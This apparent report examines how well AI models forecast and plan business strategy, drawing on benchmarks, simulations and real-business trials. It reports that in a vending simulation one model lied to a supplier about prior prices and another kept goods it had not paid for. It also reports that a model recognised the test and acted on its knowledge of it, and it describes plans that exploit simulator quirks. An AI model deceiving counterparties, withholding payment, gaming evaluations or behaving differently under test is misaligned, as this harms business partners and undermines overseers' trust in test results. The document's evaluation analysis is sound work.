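*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of forecasting studies, describes a system that scored 0.108 on two sets of already answered ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.111 for the median superforecaster. Leaked answers could account for that whole lead. A forecaster who knows the answer scores close to 0, so leaks would need to have given away the answers to only 3% of the questions. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results, but each question can involve many searches, so the share of affected questions may well be higher. The developers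 also tested the system on 64 live markets, too few to distinguish it from the market consensus.

The same problem affects famous business cases. A model that recommends the strategy a successful company followed may just remember that it worked. Removing the company's name helps only a little if the product, the year and the rivals still identify it. A fairer test uses decisions made after the model's training ended, with a fixed set of documents saved before the results came in. The surest method is to record forecasts now and check them when the results are known.

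### Simulated businesses

A simulation lets a company try a plan many times and change one thing at a time. The best-known test of AI models in a simulated business is Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. In the paper that introduced it (Petersson, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong, for example because it forgot an order or misread a delivery schedule. A single run could therefore be very misleading about how well a model performs.

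In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the model starts with $500 and tries to make as much money as it can in a simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 over five runs. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Gemini 4 Carbon had reached $16,484 by November 2026. That is about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make, according to Epoch AI's page on *Vending-Bench 2*. The estimate does not come from a person's run.

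Competition lowers these profits. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) compared three models running vending machines alone and at a shared location. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 alone and $10,530 against the other two, or 27% less. The other two made 12% and 25% less than they had alone. A simulation of the Brazilian market in which rivals never change their prices would probably overstate profits too.

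The models also earned money in ways that a real company could not accept. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so it leaves out any later losses from a damaged reputation. GPT-6 Astra didn't lie and made more money than any of the three, so a high score didn't require dishonesty. A company using a simulation should therefore check how a plan made money as well as how much it made.

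Some plans succeed only because of a quirk in the simulator. Suppose the programmer assumes that a 1% price rise always reduces sales by about 0.8%. That may be accurate for small changes, but if the formula has no limit, multiplying the price by 1,000 cuts sales to about 1/250 of their former level and still quadruples revenue. A person would notice that price, but a generator that tries thousands of plans can find ways to exploit the formula that look reasonable. The company can rerun the best plans with different assumptions about customers, rivals and costs, preferably in a second simulator that another team built and the generator has never used. A plan that wins in only one of these tests probably depends on a quirk.

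A model may also recognise the simulator. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 identified the test as Vending-Bench and recalled from the paper that each product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a set sensitivity to price. It flagged failing suppliers as possible traps and complaining customers as a possible part of the test. It placed small orders, missed wholesale discounts and paid about 40% more for the same goods, finishing twelfth with $9,628. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score. Recognising the test seems not to have helped the model here, but a planner with the demand formula could just as easily exploit it.

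### Rating plans and arguments

Experienced people can judge a plan without waiting for its results, and models may be able to imitate them. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) used material from a startup accelerator and a startup competition, and concluded that language models could write and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. This supports using a model to sort many plans. But the study compared the models' evaluations with investors' opinions rather than with the businesses' later success, so a model could match investors closely and share their mistakes.

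Investors also have different goals from the company in this example. An investor with thirty startups may prefer a plan with a 5% chance of enormous success, because one big winner can pay for the failures, but a company that can afford only one foreign entry may prefer a smaller, safer profit. Before using ratings from investors or models, the company should specify whose money is at risk and how much it can afford to lose.

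Another approach is to rate the arguments in a plan instead of the whole plan. Redwood Research's LMCA, the benchmark of philosophical and other conceptual arguments that Todd cited, does this. Raters score each argument on seven dimensions, including strength, correctness and how central it is to the position it addresses. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. According to Epoch AI, Redwood estimates that the best achievable score is about 85, based on about 50 arguments that several people rated independently.

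Correlation measures whether a model puts arguments in the right order with roughly the right spacing. A model that rated every argument 20 points too high would have the same correlation, so a company could use such a judge to compare arguments but not to decide whether one was good enough. Setting the standard also takes a lot of work. Anthropic notes that the raters discussed those 50 arguments for seven to eight hours in total. It also describes a way to judge new arguments that takes less work. A model that is shown the rubric and three arguments already rated by experts can rate a fourth fairly accurately. A company could have experts rate a few arguments for and against Brazil and use them as examples.

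TastEval measures a different skill, choosing informative experiments. As Todd describes it, a model designs experiments to improve a result, such as how well another model performs after training for a specific task. A model with better judgement reaches the same result with less computing power, so the benchmark can measure judgement without asking anyone's opinion. Todd reports that progress on it sped up around the start of 2026. This works because the experiments are quick and repeatable. For the company, the nearest equivalent is finding a good price in Brazil with as few local trials as possible.

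When the only standard is expert preference, models do worse. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. To get consistent answers, they had researchers discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, then kept only the strongly held preferences. They estimate that a researcher would match these 92 preferences 77% of the time. Fable 5 matched 60%, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with so few pairs. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators said it is unclear how far training on one benchmark of this kind improves results on others. A judge that does well on research proposals therefore needs a separate test on market-entry plans.

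Citations are an easier way to measure research judgement, but like other proxies, they may not track what they are meant to measure. *TastyBench* asked models to predict how quickly papers would collect citations. Leading models did badly, and the benchmark's creators suspect that citation speed is a poor measure of a project's value.

### Trials with real businesses

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how, in December 2026, Andon Labs had three AI models each run five real businesses. It gave each model $1,000 per business, along with bank accounts, web hosting and a browser, and let the models choose what to sell. All 15 businesses lost money.

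| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first because it spent little on advertising and turned customers away when it doubted that it could deliver within the required 24 hours. Fable 5.2 found most of the customers but paid too much for them. The ranking is uncertain because one of Fable's businesses, which printed funeral programmes, accounts for half of its total loss and also brought in the most revenue of any business it ran.

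The test shows that these models could not make a quick profit unaided. It reveals less about their strategies, because 77 hours is too short for most advertising to earn back its cost. A company that judged its Brazilian entry by the first week's profit would likewise favour doing nothing. A small field trial is more useful for testing a particular assumption, such as whether customers will pay the planned price. The company can base the trial's length on how long customers usually take to buy, and choose the cities at random.

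A longer experiment in Kenya tested business advice on real firms. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 entrepreneurs and randomly chose who would get an AI adviser based on GPT-4. The entrepreneurs contacted it through WhatsApp, and the researchers then tracked their businesses, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

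The final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found no clear average effect on revenue or profit. But businesses that were doing badly before the experiment did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those that were doing well may have gained more than 15%. The evidence for the gap between the two effects, which was over 0.2 standard deviations, is stronger than the evidence for the successful businesses' gain.

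The two groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they seem to have differed in which advice they followed. A judge or a panel of experts who saw only the adviser's messages would therefore have given both groups about the same score. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may give fewer harmful suggestions, but someone reading a plan with twenty recommendations still has to decide which to carry out first.

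The company can test for this before it enters Brazil by giving the memo to several of the managers who would run the business there and asking each one separately which recommendations they would act on and in what order. Experts can then rate those choices instead of the memo. If most of the managers would start with the weakest recommendations, the memo needs rewriting, even if every reviewer approved it.
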